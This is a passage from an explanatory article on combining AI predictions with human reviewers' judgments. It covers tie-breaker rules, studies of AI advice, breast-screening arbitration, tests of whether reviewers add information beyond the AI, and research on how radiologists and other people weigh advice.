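| 80% | 94% | 96% |
| 88% | 98% | 98.6% |

The rule can produce wrong decisions even with a perfect AI, because two mistaken reviewers can outvote it. The rule's accuracy is h² + 2h(1 − h)a, so when reviewers are 70% accurate, each percentage point of improvement in the AI's accuracy adds only 0.42 points to the rule's.

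If the two reviewers differ in skill, the hospital multiplies their odds instead of squaring them. A trainee at 70% and a consultant at 88% together improve on any AI that is less than about 94.5% accurate. Their order doesn't affect accuracy, because both must disagree with the AI to overrule it. But the first reader has to see every scan and the tie-breaker sees only the disputed ones, so it makes sense for the consultant to be the tie-breaker.

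In the earlier example, adding two radiologists with 88% accuracy halved the classifier's 50 errors, but only because the radiologists' errors were uncorrelated with each other. If they tend to miss the same tumours, they outvote a correct AI more often. At a correlation of 0.26 between their errors, the majority vote makes about as many errors as the AI alone. At 0.5, it makes about 72, compared with the AI's 50. This happens even if neither radiologist's errors are correlated with the AI's.

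Real data look more like the pessimistic case. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applied the rule to six existing datasets: two on skin cancer, two on geopolitical forecasting, one on deepfake videos and one on whether defendants would be arrested again. The rule did worse than the AI alone in all six, including the rearrest data, where the AI was only slightly better than people. It did beat votes of 15 people, and it beat a majority vote of three in all six datasets, by 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points, with 28% to 44% fewer human judgments.

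Berger and colleagues attribute this to correlations among the answers. In five of the six datasets, people's answers were more correlated with one another's than with the AI's. A second human vote therefore added less new information than the simple formula assumes. With the measured correlations included, their model predicted that the rule would beat the human majority and lose to the AI in every dataset.

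### Tie-breakers compared with AI advice

When the AI isn't allowed to decide alone, the usual alternative to the tie-breaker rule is to give a person the AI's answer as advice and let them decide. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger and colleagues compared the tie-breaker rule with this advice approach on ten datasets, with over 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people. Doctors classified skin lesions and growths in the bowel. Other participants judged online reviews, news headlines, deepfakes and the risk of rearrest.

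The researchers simulated the tie-breaker rule, so nobody worked under it. For each case, they applied the rule to the answers of every possible pair of people who had worked without AI. They then compared the results with the decisions of people who had received the AI's advice.

The rule was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The pooled gain was 4.45 points (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). The rule needed a tie-breaker in 20% of cases in the dataset where experienced endoscopists examined the bowel, and in 22% to 49% of cases in the other nine. The comparison is therefore between one person with advice and a process that often uses two. Berger and colleagues acknowledge the extra labour, which a hospital would have to weigh against the gain.

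The least accurate people gained the most from having a tie-breaker. The researchers divided people into thirds by their accuracy without AI, using the datasets in which the same people worked with and without it. Having a low performer answer first and a tie-breaker settle disagreements beat giving that person advice by 8 points, compared with 1.9 points for high performers. But when the tie-breaker was a low performer, the rule did slightly worse than advice.

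The source of the gain is clearest in cases where the AI disagreed with a person's unaided answer. Across the ten datasets, the AI was right 77% of the time. It disagreed and was right in 21% of all cases, and disagreed and was wrong in 13%. In disagreements where the AI was right, tie-breakers sided with it 71% of the time, while people who received its advice adopted it 34% of the time. Where the AI was wrong, tie-breakers rejected its answer 47% of the time, and people with advice rejected it 80% of the time. The people with advice mostly kept their own answers, whether or not the AI was right.

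The table applies these rates to the 340 disagreements that would occur in 1,000 cases, which gives a rough comparison with the AI alone.

| Who settles the disagreement | Right answers when the AI is right (210 cases) | Right answers when the AI is wrong (130 cases) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's answer stands | 210 | 0 | 210 |
| A blind tie-breaker | 149 | 61 | 210 |
| The first person, after seeing the AI's advice | 71 | 104 | 175 |

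On average, the tie-breaker rule did about as well as the AI alone, so people given advice would have gained about as much by always following it. The results varied across the ten tasks. In the datasets where people with advice did better than the AI, the rule did better than both. Where people with advice did worse than the AI, the rule did better than they did but still worse than the AI.

Shared errors probably explain why the rule didn't do better. The rates imply that people working alone were right on about 69% of cases. If everyone's errors had been uncorrelated, the formula would put the rule's accuracy at about 80.5%, well above the AI's 77%. But some cases mislead both people and the AI. Blind tie-breakers chose the AI's wrong answer more often than not, without having seen it.

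The advice-taking rates are less certain than the accuracy figures. In four of the ten datasets, different people worked with and without advice, so the researchers had to infer how many had changed their minds. They counted acceptance as zero on cases where everyone already agreed with the AI, which lowers the estimated rates. The true rate may therefore be somewhat higher than the estimated 34%.

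### The signal detection model

To explain why advice does badly, Berger and colleagues borrow a method from the study of perception called signal detection theory. It separates a person's ability to tell two things apart from a general tendency to answer one way. Here, the things to tell apart are right and wrong AI advice. Let H be the share of right contrary advice that a person accepts (the hit rate) and F the share of wrong contrary advice that the person accepts (the false alarm rate). The two measures are

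discrimination: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

bias: c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A discrimination of zero means the person can't tell right advice from wrong. A positive bias means they tend to reject advice, whether it's right or wrong.

The people who received advice accepted 34% of the AI's right answers (H) and 20% of its wrong ones (F), which gives a discrimination of 0.43 and a bias of 0.63. They were poor at judging the advice and reluctant to take it. The tie-breakers accepted 71% of right answers and 53% of wrong ones, which gives a discrimination of 0.48 and a bias of −0.31. They were hardly any better at separating the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. They did better mainly because they sided with the AI more often, which helps when the AI is right in most disagreements.

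The model also gives the accuracy of a person with advice, assuming that nobody changes an answer the AI agrees with:

ha + h(1 − a)(1 − F) + (1 − h)aH

The formula's terms cover the cases where the person and the advice are both right, where the person rightly rejects the advice, and where the person rightly accepts it. The model used this formula and the accuracy of the tie-breaker rule to predict which arrangement would perform best, and it was correct in 37 of 41 comparisons.

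When the AI is much more accurate than the reviewers, people who see its advice can beat the tie-breaker rule without being good at judging that advice. With the AI at 95% and reviewers at 70%, as before, someone who can't tell right advice from wrong still does better than the rule by accepting, at random, more than 76% of the AI's answers that differ from their own. Whether the rule beats advice in such a setting therefore depends mostly on how often people keep their own answer when the AI disagrees, which experiments on advice-taking can measure.

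Explanations of the AI's reasoning did not reliably help people judge its advice. Berger and colleagues compared the rule with 16 versions of explained AI, using another 50,390 decisions. The rule was more accurate in 11 comparisons and less accurate in three. This tally slightly overstates the rule's advantage, because in three of those 11 comparisons people saw highlighted words or similar examples but not the AI's answer.

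### Where the reviewers know almost nothing

All three losses came from one task, in which people had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. (This experiment was separate from the hotel-review study described earlier.) People working alone were right 51% of the time, while the AI was right 87% of the time.

When reviewers are 51% accurate, the tie-breaker rule can beat the AI only if the AI's accuracy is below about 52%. A reviewer's disagreement raises the chance that the AI is wrong only from 13% to about 13.5%, so it is almost useless as a signal. The first reviewer disagreed with the AI in about half the cases, and the rule then gave the decision to a second reviewer who was also close to guessing. The formula gives the rule an accuracy of about 70%, 17 points below the AI alone.

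The rule still beat ordinary advice on this task by 6.6 points, because people rejected so much of what the AI told them. In a study that compared only those two arrangements, the hotel reviews would have looked like the rule's biggest success. When the experimenters also told people how accurate the AI was, people with advice did 6 points better than the rule, but still about 11 points worse than the AI. Keeping the reviewers blind prevented the AI from influencing their answers, but those answers contained almost no information.

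### Arbitration in breast screening

Arbitration in British breast screening already works much like the tie-breaker rule. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* estimates that replacing one of the readers with AI would reduce human screening reads by 46% and increase arbitration reads by 60%, so more decisions would depend on the arbitrators.

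Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested arbitration with real arbitrators. They used past scans from 50,000 women, and 22 readers settled the 8,732 cases that needed arbitration. After arbitration, a human paired with an AI did no worse than two humans, within a margin of 5%, both at finding cancers and at clearing healthy women.

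The arbitrators corrected many of the AI's false alarms. They also overruled it when it flagged some women whose cancers were found only later, between screenings or at the next one. Google's *How AI can improve breast cancer detection in the UK* describes these as cancers that would otherwise have gone undetected, and calls for research on building specialists' trust in the AI. Distrust may be part of the problem if arbitrators know which opinion came from the AI, but an arbitrator who doesn't know could also miss a faint tumour.

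## Testing whether the reviewer knows anything the AI does not

A hospital may know exactly how often its radiologists and its AI are right without knowing whether to combine their answers. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) cites a proof that a rule based only on the two accuracies generally can't be more accurate than both the radiologists and the AI. The hospital also needs to know the radiologists' added information, which is how much their answers help identify the correct diagnosis once the AI's answers are known.

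### Added information and accuracy

Amin and colleagues define the value of a piece of information as the most it can reduce expected loss when somebody uses it perfectly, compared with the best decision made without it. They use this to define what an AI adds to a human's knowledge. With the roles exchanged, let v(A) be the value of the AI's judgment and v(A, H) the value of the AI's and the human's judgments together. The reviewer's added information is then

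v(H | A) = v(A, H) − v(A)

The value that the reviewer's judgment adds to the AI's output can't be negative, because a perfect decision-maker can always ignore the reviewer. It can be smaller or larger than the value of the reviewer's judgment alone. In an example from Guo and colleagues where it is larger, the right answer depends on whether two random bits differ. Either bit alone is useless, but together they determine the answer.

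Suppose an AI answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 100 wrong. Two reviewers, X and Y, answer the same questions without seeing the AI's answers. (The figures are invented.)

| | Reviewer X | Reviewer Y |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers on the 900 cases the AI gets right | 810 | 540 |
| Right answers on the 100 cases the AI gets wrong | 10 | 60 |
| Solo accuracy | 82% | 60% |
| AI's error rate when the reviewer agrees with it | 10% | 6.9% |
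| AI's error rate when the reviewer disagrees with it | 10% | 14.3% |

X agrees with the AI 90% of the time, whether the AI is right or wrong. If the same pattern holds for the AI's yes answers and its no answers separately, the AI's chance of being wrong stays at 10% whatever X answers, so X's answers add no information. Somebody who copied the AI but changed one answer in ten at random would produce the same figures. Y is 22 percentage points less accurate than X, but Y's answers change the probability that the AI is wrong.

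X gets 10 cases right that the AI gets wrong. The psychologist Paul Meehl called such cases "broken leg" cases. A formula might predict that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg can predict better. But X also disagrees with the AI on 90 cases where the AI is right, and nothing distinguishes the 10 cases from the 90. So although the share of cases that only humans get right matters when deciding what to send to them, it is not enough to show that a reviewer adds information.

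The value of Y's information depends on what the hospital can do with it. If the hospital has to choose between the AI's answer and Y's, the information is worth nothing, because the AI is still right in 86% of their disagreements. Suppose instead that the hospital can order a further check that always reveals the truth, and that an uncorrected error costs as much as nine checks. Accepting all the AI's answers then costs as much as 900 checks. Checking the 420 cases where Y disagrees with the AI leaves 40 errors, which brings the total cost to that of 780 checks. Checking the 100 cases where X disagrees leaves 90 errors and brings the total to 910, which is worse than not checking at all.

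Y is useful only if avoiding an error is worth between 7 and 14.5 checks. If it is worth fewer, no check is worthwhile, and if it is worth more, the hospital should check everything. Guo and colleagues compare AI models by calculating the value of each model's information at every possible threshold for acting. A model that is more informative at all thresholds is more informative for any decision.

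### The swap test

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, propose a test of whether experts know something that is missing from an algorithm's data. It works as follows:

1. Find pairs of patients who look identical in the data the algorithm uses.
2. For each pair, toss a coin, and if it lands heads, swap the doctors' decisions about the two patients.
3. Count the errors in the shuffled decisions, and repeat the shuffling many times.
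4. Calculate how often the shuffled decisions do at least as well as the real ones.

If the doctors know nothing beyond the data, chance determines which of two patients with identical data they send home, and swapping the decisions makes no difference on average. If the real decisions do better than nearly all the shuffled ones, the doctors must have used something outside the data to tell the patients apart.

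Alur and colleagues ran the test on 3,617 patients who came to emergency rooms with bleeding in the digestive tract. The algorithm was the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which adds up points for nine items such as blood pressure and haemoglobin. The doctors decided whom to admit. The researchers counted an admission as correct if the patient later needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, or died or came back within 30 days.

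By that standard, the doctors were right 55% of the time. Admitting every patient with a score above 7 would have been right 79% of the time. That comparison is a little unfair to the doctors, because they admitted 99% of the patients who needed it, while the rule would have admitted only 73%. But with the cutoff lowered to 1, the rule would have admitted 98% of those patients and been right 60% of the time, still more often than the doctors.

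The doctors nevertheless passed the test. Among 1,000 pairs of identical patients, swapping the decisions would have added errors in 42 pairs and removed errors in 2. It would have made no difference in the other 956, usually because both patients had received the same decision or had the same outcome. If the doctors had known nothing extra, the 44 pairs affected by swapping should have split about evenly between added and removed errors. None of the 1,000 shuffles did as well as the real decisions.

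One weakness is that the admission decision can affect the recorded outcome. A patient sent home who later went to a hospital outside the network counts as a correct discharge, which makes the doctors look better informed than they were. Alur and colleagues think the problem is limited because specialists, not the emergency doctors, decided on urgent treatment, and because the network dominates its region.

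The result also shows only that no algorithm using the nine items alone could capture everything the doctors knew. It doesn't show whether an AI that reads the whole medical record could. A hospital that wants to test reviewers against a particular AI can match patients on that AI's output instead. This also works for images, where no two inputs are identical. When Alur and colleagues matched patients on the score itself, the split was 36 to 3.

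The reviewers should be blind for such a test, because a radiologist who has seen the AI's answer may have dropped a correct objection.

### Cases the algorithms cannot tell apart

Passing the swap test doesn't show for which patients the doctor's opinion helps. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024) sorted 2,893 of the emergency patients into 669 groups, with the patients in each group identical on all nine items. Most groups had only a handful of patients, too few to measure anything.

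Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, use larger groups. They choose a set of algorithms and sort the cases so that, within each group, none of those algorithms has any real power to predict the outcome. If the human's answers still go with the outcome inside a group, the human is adding something. They prove that using the human's answer there reduces the mean squared error, compared with the best algorithm in the set, by at least

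4 × (covariance of the human's answer with the outcome)²

minus a small allowance for imperfect grouping. For instance, suppose that half the patients in a group are ill and a doctor calls half of them ill, with 60% accuracy. The covariance is 0.05, so the error falls by 0.01, from 0.25 to 0.24.

In a test of the method, eight algorithms from a public competition and three radiologists checked 500 chest X-rays for a collapsed lung. Overall, the radiologists did no better than the algorithms. But all eight algorithms reported a collapse in the same 148 patients, about 30% of the total. Within that group, the algorithms could not tell which patients had a collapse, while the radiologists partly could. One radiologist recognised 84% of the true cases and correctly cleared 43% of the patients without a collapse.

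These rates imply that 106 of the 148 patients had a collapsed lung and 42 did not. The algorithms were wrong 51% of the time when the first radiologist disagreed with them, compared with 21% when the radiologist agreed. Even so, letting the first radiologist overrule the algorithms would have corrected 18 errors and created 17. The second radiologist would have corrected 20 and created 29, and the third would have corrected 8 and created 7. As with reviewer Y, a radiologist's disagreement helps in deciding whom to examine again but is almost no help in deciding when to overrule the algorithms.

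The study may make the radiologists look better than they are, for two reasons. It treated the majority vote of five other radiologists as the correct answer, and those five may share the habits of the radiologists being tested. It also used the algorithms' yes-or-no answers for the comparison, and the probabilities behind those answers might have separated some of the 148 patients.

### How large the added information is

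Guo and colleagues estimate how much information the human's answer adds by fitting two statistical models to past cases, one with that answer and one without, and comparing how well the resulting decisions turn out. The models have to be tested on cases they were not fitted to, because otherwise even a useless extra input will seem to help.

They applied this to five AI models and radiologists' written reports on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital. Blood tests determined whether each patient had a heart problem, so the radiologists were not judged against their own readings. The reports added information to all five models, although a simple program had reduced each report to "positive", "negative" or "uncertain" and probably lost some of what the radiologist had written. Each model also supplied at least 20% of the total available information that the reports had missed.

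The results were less favourable to people in a second dataset, on deepfake videos, where the AI's predictions carried about 65% of the available information and people's unaided judgments about 15%. The two relied on different evidence. The AI's predictions reflected flickering faces more than people's judgments did, and people's judgments reflected whether someone in the video had dark skin more than the AI's did.

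A reviewer's extra information can be statistically clear but improve predictions only slightly. The swap test found overwhelming evidence that the doctors in Alur and colleagues' study knew something extra. But when Alur and colleagues compared predictions with and without the doctors' decisions, using data set aside from 724 emergency patients, the decisions lowered the mean squared error only from 0.144 to 0.136, about 6%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

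The estimates also depend on the statistical model. Guo and colleagues prove that the estimation error is small if the fitted probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. They estimated the total information in the chest X-ray data with three common methods and got 0.076, 0.086 and 0.108. A reviewer's added information is usually a small difference between two such numbers, so a hospital should try several methods before it relies on the result.

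### When a gain is safe

So far the hospital has had enough past cases to learn how the reviewer's answers relate to the truth. Byun and Wilder study decisions made without enough such cases. In their setup, a human decision-maker knows their own record but not how well an AI's predictions track the truth. The same mathematics applies to a hospital that knows its AI's record but not a new reviewer's.

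If the hospital knew everything, any added information would help, even if the best weight on the reviewer's answer turned out to be negative. A hospital that doesn't know the reviewer's quality needs a weight that helps under every possibility it takes seriously. For numerical estimates with normally distributed errors, Byun and Wilder prove that a positive weight with this guarantee exists only if

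γ < δ × s

Here δ is the lowest covariance the hospital considers possible between the reviewer's answers and the truth, and γ is the highest it considers possible between the reviewer's errors and the AI's. The variable s is the share of the variance in the AI's answers that comes from error.

If the errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, γ is zero or less. The hospital then only needs to believe that the reviewer's answers have some positive relationship with the truth for a small enough weight to be safe. If the errors are positively correlated, the hospital needs firmer evidence that the reviewer is good. As the AI gets more accurate, s shrinks and the condition becomes harder to meet.

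In the earlier tumour example, the condition reduces to the limit already derived, a correlation below 0.5.

Byun and Wilder's forecasting data are mostly examples of the difficult case. On ForecastBench, which supplied 7,383 human forecasts, GPT-5's errors were already almost perfectly correlated with human errors. Asking the model to predict and correct human errors raised the correlation to 0.995. Asking it to be contrarian lowered the correlation to 0.498 and more than halved the model's error. Even then, the cautious combination of human and model improved only from 0.154 to 0.153.

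### Where added information comes from

In the simplest case, the reviewer has information that the AI doesn't. Blood thinners make severe bleeding more likely, but the Glasgow-Blatchford score doesn't include them, and Alur and colleagues note that a patient's electronic record may not mention them either. An emergency doctor can ask about them and examine the patient, and a radiologist may know the clinical history behind a scan.

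People can also see things that nobody has turned into data. In another dataset that Alur and colleagues used, people looked at photos of groups who had tried to solve an escape-room puzzle and guessed whether each group had succeeded. An algorithm using 33 recorded features, such as the number of people and their ages, was right 72% of the time, while the best group of guessers was right 67% of the time. The guesses still carried information that decision trees of limited depth could not extract from the 33 features. But the algorithm did not have the photos, so an AI that could look at them might have picked up the same information.

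Tacit knowledge, meaning skill that experts can't put into words, is harder to identify. The radiologists looking for collapsed lungs saw the same images as the algorithms, so whatever they added came from reading the images differently. Such an advantage holds only over particular algorithms, and a better algorithm may learn to read the images the same way.

Giving the AI the missing fact can remove the reviewer's advantage. Alur and colleagues simulated an expert who knew two relevant facts and an algorithm that knew one. The expert used the facts so crudely that their squared error was twice the algorithm's, but the swap test still detected the extra knowledge in 94% of runs. When the researchers matched cases on both facts, the test reported extra knowledge in 3% of runs, no more than chance would produce.

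Amin and colleagues model human and AI knowledge as draws from a common pool of facts. They show that as an AI learns more of the facts it has access to, the share of its knowledge that the human also has stays about the same, but the human has less to add. Suppose an AI could learn 100 equally useful facts, and a doctor knows 40 of them plus 10 that only someone in the room can know. If the AI has learned 50 of the 100, the doctor will typically know 20 of those and add 30 others. If the AI has learned all 100, the doctor knows 40 of them and adds only 10. The doctor knows 40% of the AI's facts in both cases.

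If the doctor's extra knowledge consists mostly of observations about the patient, the hospital may gain more by recording them than by asking for a second verdict. The method of Alur and colleagues allows for this because it can use a doctor's free-text notes in place of a yes-or-no answer. A note that the patient takes blood thinners gives the AI more information than "admit" alone.

### How many labelled cases a test needs

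All these tests need cases where the hospital has since learned the right answer, and the number of AI errors among those cases is usually the limit. For an 80% chance of detecting that reviewer Y knows something the AI does not, using a one-sided test at the usual 5% level, the hospital needs about 400 cases, which will include about 40 AI errors. If the AI is wrong only 1% of the time and Y is unchanged, the hospital needs about 3,700 cases, which will include about 37 errors. With 100 cases and the original AI, the test would miss Y's knowledge about two times in three, so a negative result from a small trial is weak evidence that a reviewer adds nothing.

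The swap test can need even more data. Alur and colleagues simulated an expert who, given two identical-looking cases, could tell which was which 60% of the time. With 1,200 cases and 150 pairs, the test detected this expert about 80% of the time. With 200 cases and 25 pairs, it reached that rate only for experts who were right about 75% of the time. Every pair in these simulations was informative, compared with only 44 of 1,000 in the emergency data.

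Loosening the match to get more pairs risks a false positive. In a simulation with 500 cases and an expert who knew nothing extra, using every case forced the test to pair dissimilar patients, and the test wrongly reported extra knowledge every time.

To save reviewers' time, a hospital can mix 75 past cases the AI is known to have got wrong with 75 it got right, and have the reviewer read all 150 blind. That is enough to detect reviewer Y, however rare the AI's errors are in practice. If the AI is very accurate, the hospital still needs thousands of labelled cases to find 75 errors, and reviewers may behave differently when hard cases are unusually common.

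The result may not last. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, point out that researchers know little about whether measured complementarity survives an update to the AI. The hospital should therefore test again after each update. This takes much less work if it has kept blind readings from an ordinary sample of cases, since it can run the new model on those cases and compare the results with the readings. Readings that radiologists made after seeing the previous model's output are less useful, because they partly reflect that model.

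## How people use advice once they have their own answer

Giving the radiologist's measurement a weight of 14% improves on the AI only if somebody applies that weight. In ordinary independent-first review, nobody calculates a weight, and the radiologist sees the AI's figure and decides how far to move towards it. Most people do not move far enough, so a blind first answer can make the final one worse.

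### How far people move

Psychologists measure advice discounting by asking a person to estimate a number, showing them an adviser's estimate and asking for a final answer. The weight of advice is the share of the distance to the adviser's estimate that the person covers:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

A radiologist who first says 27 mm, sees an AI measurement of 20 mm and settles on 25 mm has given the AI a weight of 2/7, or about 29%.

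If two judges are equally accurate and err independently, each should give the other's estimate a weight of 50%. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. On average, people moved 37% of the way from their own estimate towards advice from someone described in neutral terms. They moved 32% of the way if the description suggested poor advice and 48%, slightly less than equal weight, if it suggested good advice.

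Equal weighting gives far too little weight to an AI whose typical error is half the radiologist's. The table uses the invented tumour example again, in which the AI is typically off by 1 mm, the blinded radiologist is typically off by 2 mm, and their errors have a correlation of 0.2.

| How far the radiologist moves towards the AI's figure | Error variance of the final answer (AI alone = 1.00) |
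|---|---|
| Not at all | 4.00 |
| 37% | 1.91 |
| 48% | 1.51 |
| 71% | 1.00 |
| 86% (the best weight) | 0.91 |

In the same example, the radiologist who saw the AI's figure before measuring had an error variance of 1.44. A radiologist who measures blind and then revises has a lower error variance only if they move at least halfway from their own measurement to the AI's.

An average can also hide the fact that people often don't change their answers at all. If the radiologist ignores the AI in 63% of cases and adopts its figure in the other 37%, regardless of who is right, the average weight of advice is still 37%. But the error variance is 2.89 instead of 1.91, because most of the final answers are the radiologist's own.

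How much people discount AI advice depends partly on the measure. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), people made a forecast and then saw advice. In a statistical fit across all rounds, advice from a company's AI had a weight of 65% and advice from a human expert had a weight of 55%. Averaging the weights across participants gave only 44% for the same human expert, because the fit counts rounds more heavily when the advice is far from the first forecast. When two AI systems advised the same person, people kept about a third of the weight on their own forecast.

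### People who did not know the question

*Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions* (Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel, 2012) tested whether people use advice better when they have no opinion of their own. In Study 1, 67 students estimated the calories in 20 foods and earned a small bonus for each answer within 15% of the truth. About half saw each food's name, gave an estimate, saw five other people's estimates and then gave a final answer. The rest saw a letter in place of the food's name and six estimates from people who knew what the food was.

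| Mean error in calories | People who knew the food | People who did not | Plain average of the available estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 76.2 | 66.0 | 55 |
| Study 2 | 76.0 | 66.1 | 54–55 |
| Study 3 | 78.2 | 63.9 | 57–58 |

Advice helped the people who knew the food, whose first estimates had a mean error of 91.2. But they kept their first answer in 52.5% of cases, whereas the people who didn't know the food answered with the first estimate on their list in only 12.3%. With six estimates available, the people who knew the food did about as well as if they had averaged two chosen at random, which would have given an error of 74.1.

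In Study 2, all 89 participants saw six estimates from other people without first recording their own, and only some participants saw the food's name. Those who did were again about 10 calories less accurate, so knowing the food was enough to produce the effect, even without commitment to a recorded answer. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel think people favour estimates close to what they already believe because they know the reasons for their own view and can't see the reasons behind anyone else's.

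Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel use "blindfolded" for participants who saw the advice without knowing which food it was about. This differs from blinding in AI review, where the radiologist examines the case without seeing the AI's output. The experiments never compared answering before seeing the advice with answering after it, so the 10-calorie gap doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost through independent-first review, or show that radiologists would do better if they saw the AI's output first.

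If anything, the results suggest that AI-first review would not stop people from discounting advice. People who knew the food had almost the same error whether they recorded a first estimate (76.2) or not (76.0). This is a rough comparison between different groups of students, who also saw slightly different advice. But a radiologist in AI-first review still looks at the scan and forms a view of it, and so may still discount the AI's advice.

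A hospital administrator who combines the radiologist's answer with the AI's without looking at the scan is the equivalent of a "blindfolded" participant. A formula can do that job better, since a simple average beat both groups in all three studies. However, equal weights suited the students only because their advisers were their peers.

Study 3 tested what happens when people see others' answers before they learn the question. Some of its 92 participants gave an estimate based only on five other people's answers, then learned the name of the food and could revise. They changed about 80% of their estimates, but their mean error rose only slightly, from 63.9 to 66.2, and stayed well below the 78.2 of people who had known the food from the start. The average confidence of those who could revise rose from 44% to 60%, although using their own knowledge had not made them more accurate.

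Having reviewers commit to the AI's answer before they open the scan would leave the hospital with no independent answer to help catch the AI's errors. The students' result also may not apply to radiologists, because the students had little to add to five estimates from people who knew the food, whereas a radiologist may see something the AI missed.

### People who saw the advice first

Across five studies in *Pushing away from representative advice*, Rader, Soll and Larrick (2015) found that people who saw advice before forming an opinion gave fewer answers close to the advice than people who answered first and then revised. They call this the push-away effect.

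The Association for Psychological Science's *Some Advice on Advice* describes two of the experiments. In one, 605 people guessed ages from photographs and earned a bonus for coming within three years. Half of them saw a suggested age before the photograph, and half saw it after making a guess. The researchers presented the suggestion as another participant's answer, but it was the median guess of a separate group, which is usually much more accurate than one person's guess.

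People who saw the suggestion first trusted it less. They started from it and settled on a somewhat higher or lower age. People who had already guessed were confident in a suggestion close to their own guess and tended to adopt it, but tended to ignore one that was far from their guess. In another of the studies, people who saw the advice first were also more likely to judge it unfavourably and to look for further clues.

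A larger experiment with 1,232 people included bad advice, such as a suggestion that a 40-year-old man was 20 or 60. People who saw the advice before answering stayed too close to it when it was bad and moved away from it when it was good. People who answered before seeing the advice were more accurate overall, though both orders led to more accurate answers than no advice.

These results are compatible with the calorie studies. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel compared people who had an opinion on the question with people who could not have one. Rader and colleagues compared people who all saw the photograph and differed only in when they saw the advice. The findings can both be true if having an opinion makes people discount advice, and forming that opinion in reaction to the advice makes them discount it more. Someone who looks at a photograph with the number 40 in mind will probably ask whether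 the man looks older or younger than 40, and will rarely conclude that 40 is exactly right.

This weakens one part of the case against independent-first review, which assumed that a lazy reviewer who sees the AI's answer first would copy it and share the AI's accuracy. People in these studies moved away from good advice, and an AI that is right 99% of the time gives good advice almost every time. But the participants were guessing ages and thought the advice came from one stranger, and a yes-or-no diagnosis leaves no room for a small adjustment. Trials that vary the order with actual AI systems are better evidence about reviewers.

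Answering first has side effects. *The Bad Thing About Good Advice* (Soll, Palley and Rader, 2022) reports that advice that agrees with a person's first answer raises their confidence but barely changes their accuracy. *What's Accessible Is Expressible* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) argues that people who have thought a question through are more likely to reveal their view when they ask for advice, which can influence the adviser. A doctor who types a tentative diagnosis into a chatbot may get an answer that leans towards it. The hospital can avoid this by giving the AI the case without the doctor's diagnosis.

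### Radiologists with a more accurate AI

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, studied radiologists advised by an AI that was better than most of them. They recruited 227, mostly through companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals, and gave them chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The radiologists estimated the probability of each finding and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two findings: cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and the middle of the chest.

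Every radiologist saw the X-ray. In some cases they also saw the AI's estimated probabilities, in others the patient's clinical history (the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), and in others both. The AI was CheXpert, an academic image classifier trained on 224,316 X-rays. It had no access to the clinical history.

Agarwal and colleagues scored the answers against the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists. They measured accuracy by the area under the curve, which is the chance that a judge gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen patient with the finding than to one without it. The AI scored 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. A statistical combination of the AI's predictions and radiologists' unaided answers scored 0.88, so the unaided answers contained information that the AI lacked, though they calculated the 0.88 from fitted values,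 which may slightly overstate the combination's accuracy.

When radiologists saw the AI's predictions, their estimates were on average 18% closer to the AI's, but on average no more accurate than without it. They also took about 4% longer. Seeing the clinical history, however, brought their estimates 4% closer to the experts' verdict.

The flat average combines gains and losses. Radiologists improved when the AI gave a finding a very low probability and got worse when it gave an intermediate one. Predictions also helped radiologists who had been unsure, but harmed those who had been confident that the finding was absent, a judgment that was right on average. About 48% of radiologists improved with the AI. According to follow-up work that Agarwal and colleagues cite, neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who would improve, but radiologists with a more realistic idea of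 their own accuracy gained more.

### Underweighting and double-counting

Someone who combined the evidence perfectly could not get worse on average by seeing the AI's prediction. To find out what the radiologists did instead, Agarwal and colleagues compared each radiologist's estimates for the same patient with and without the AI. They fitted this equation:

log(final odds) = b × (log of the AI's evidence) + d × log(own odds)

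The AI's evidence is the factor by which its prediction changes the odds of disease. A perfect reasoner gives a weight of 1 to their own evidence (d) and to the AI's (b), counting only what the AI adds to what they already know. The radiologists had a d of 0.88 and a b of 0.26, so a prediction that would by itself multiply the odds of disease by 10 multiplied theirs by only about 1.8 (10^0.26).

Underweighting the AI can't explain why some radiologists did worse with it. A radiologist whose only mistake is a low b adjusts in the right direction but not far enough, so any decision they change is one a perfect reasoner would also have changed. Agarwal and colleagues prove that underweighting alone wastes some of the AI's information but never makes a decision worse than it would have been without the AI.

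The harm comes from a mistake called signal dependence neglect, which means treating the AI's prediction as if it were unrelated to one's own reading. It is a more general form of correlation neglect. The AI's prediction partly reflects what the radiologist has already seen on the X-ray and taken into account.

In an invented example, 15% of all patients have a disease, and the AI gives one patient a 30% probability of having it. If the radiologist knew nothing else about the patient, that figure would be evidence of disease and would multiply the odds by about 2.4. But this radiologist has seen a conspicuous shadow and put the probability at 60%. Suppose that, among patients with such a shadow, the AI gives a figure as low as 30% to one in ten of those who have the disease and three in ten of those who don't. The AI's 30% is then evidence against disease for this patient, and the right estimate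 falls from 60% to 33%.

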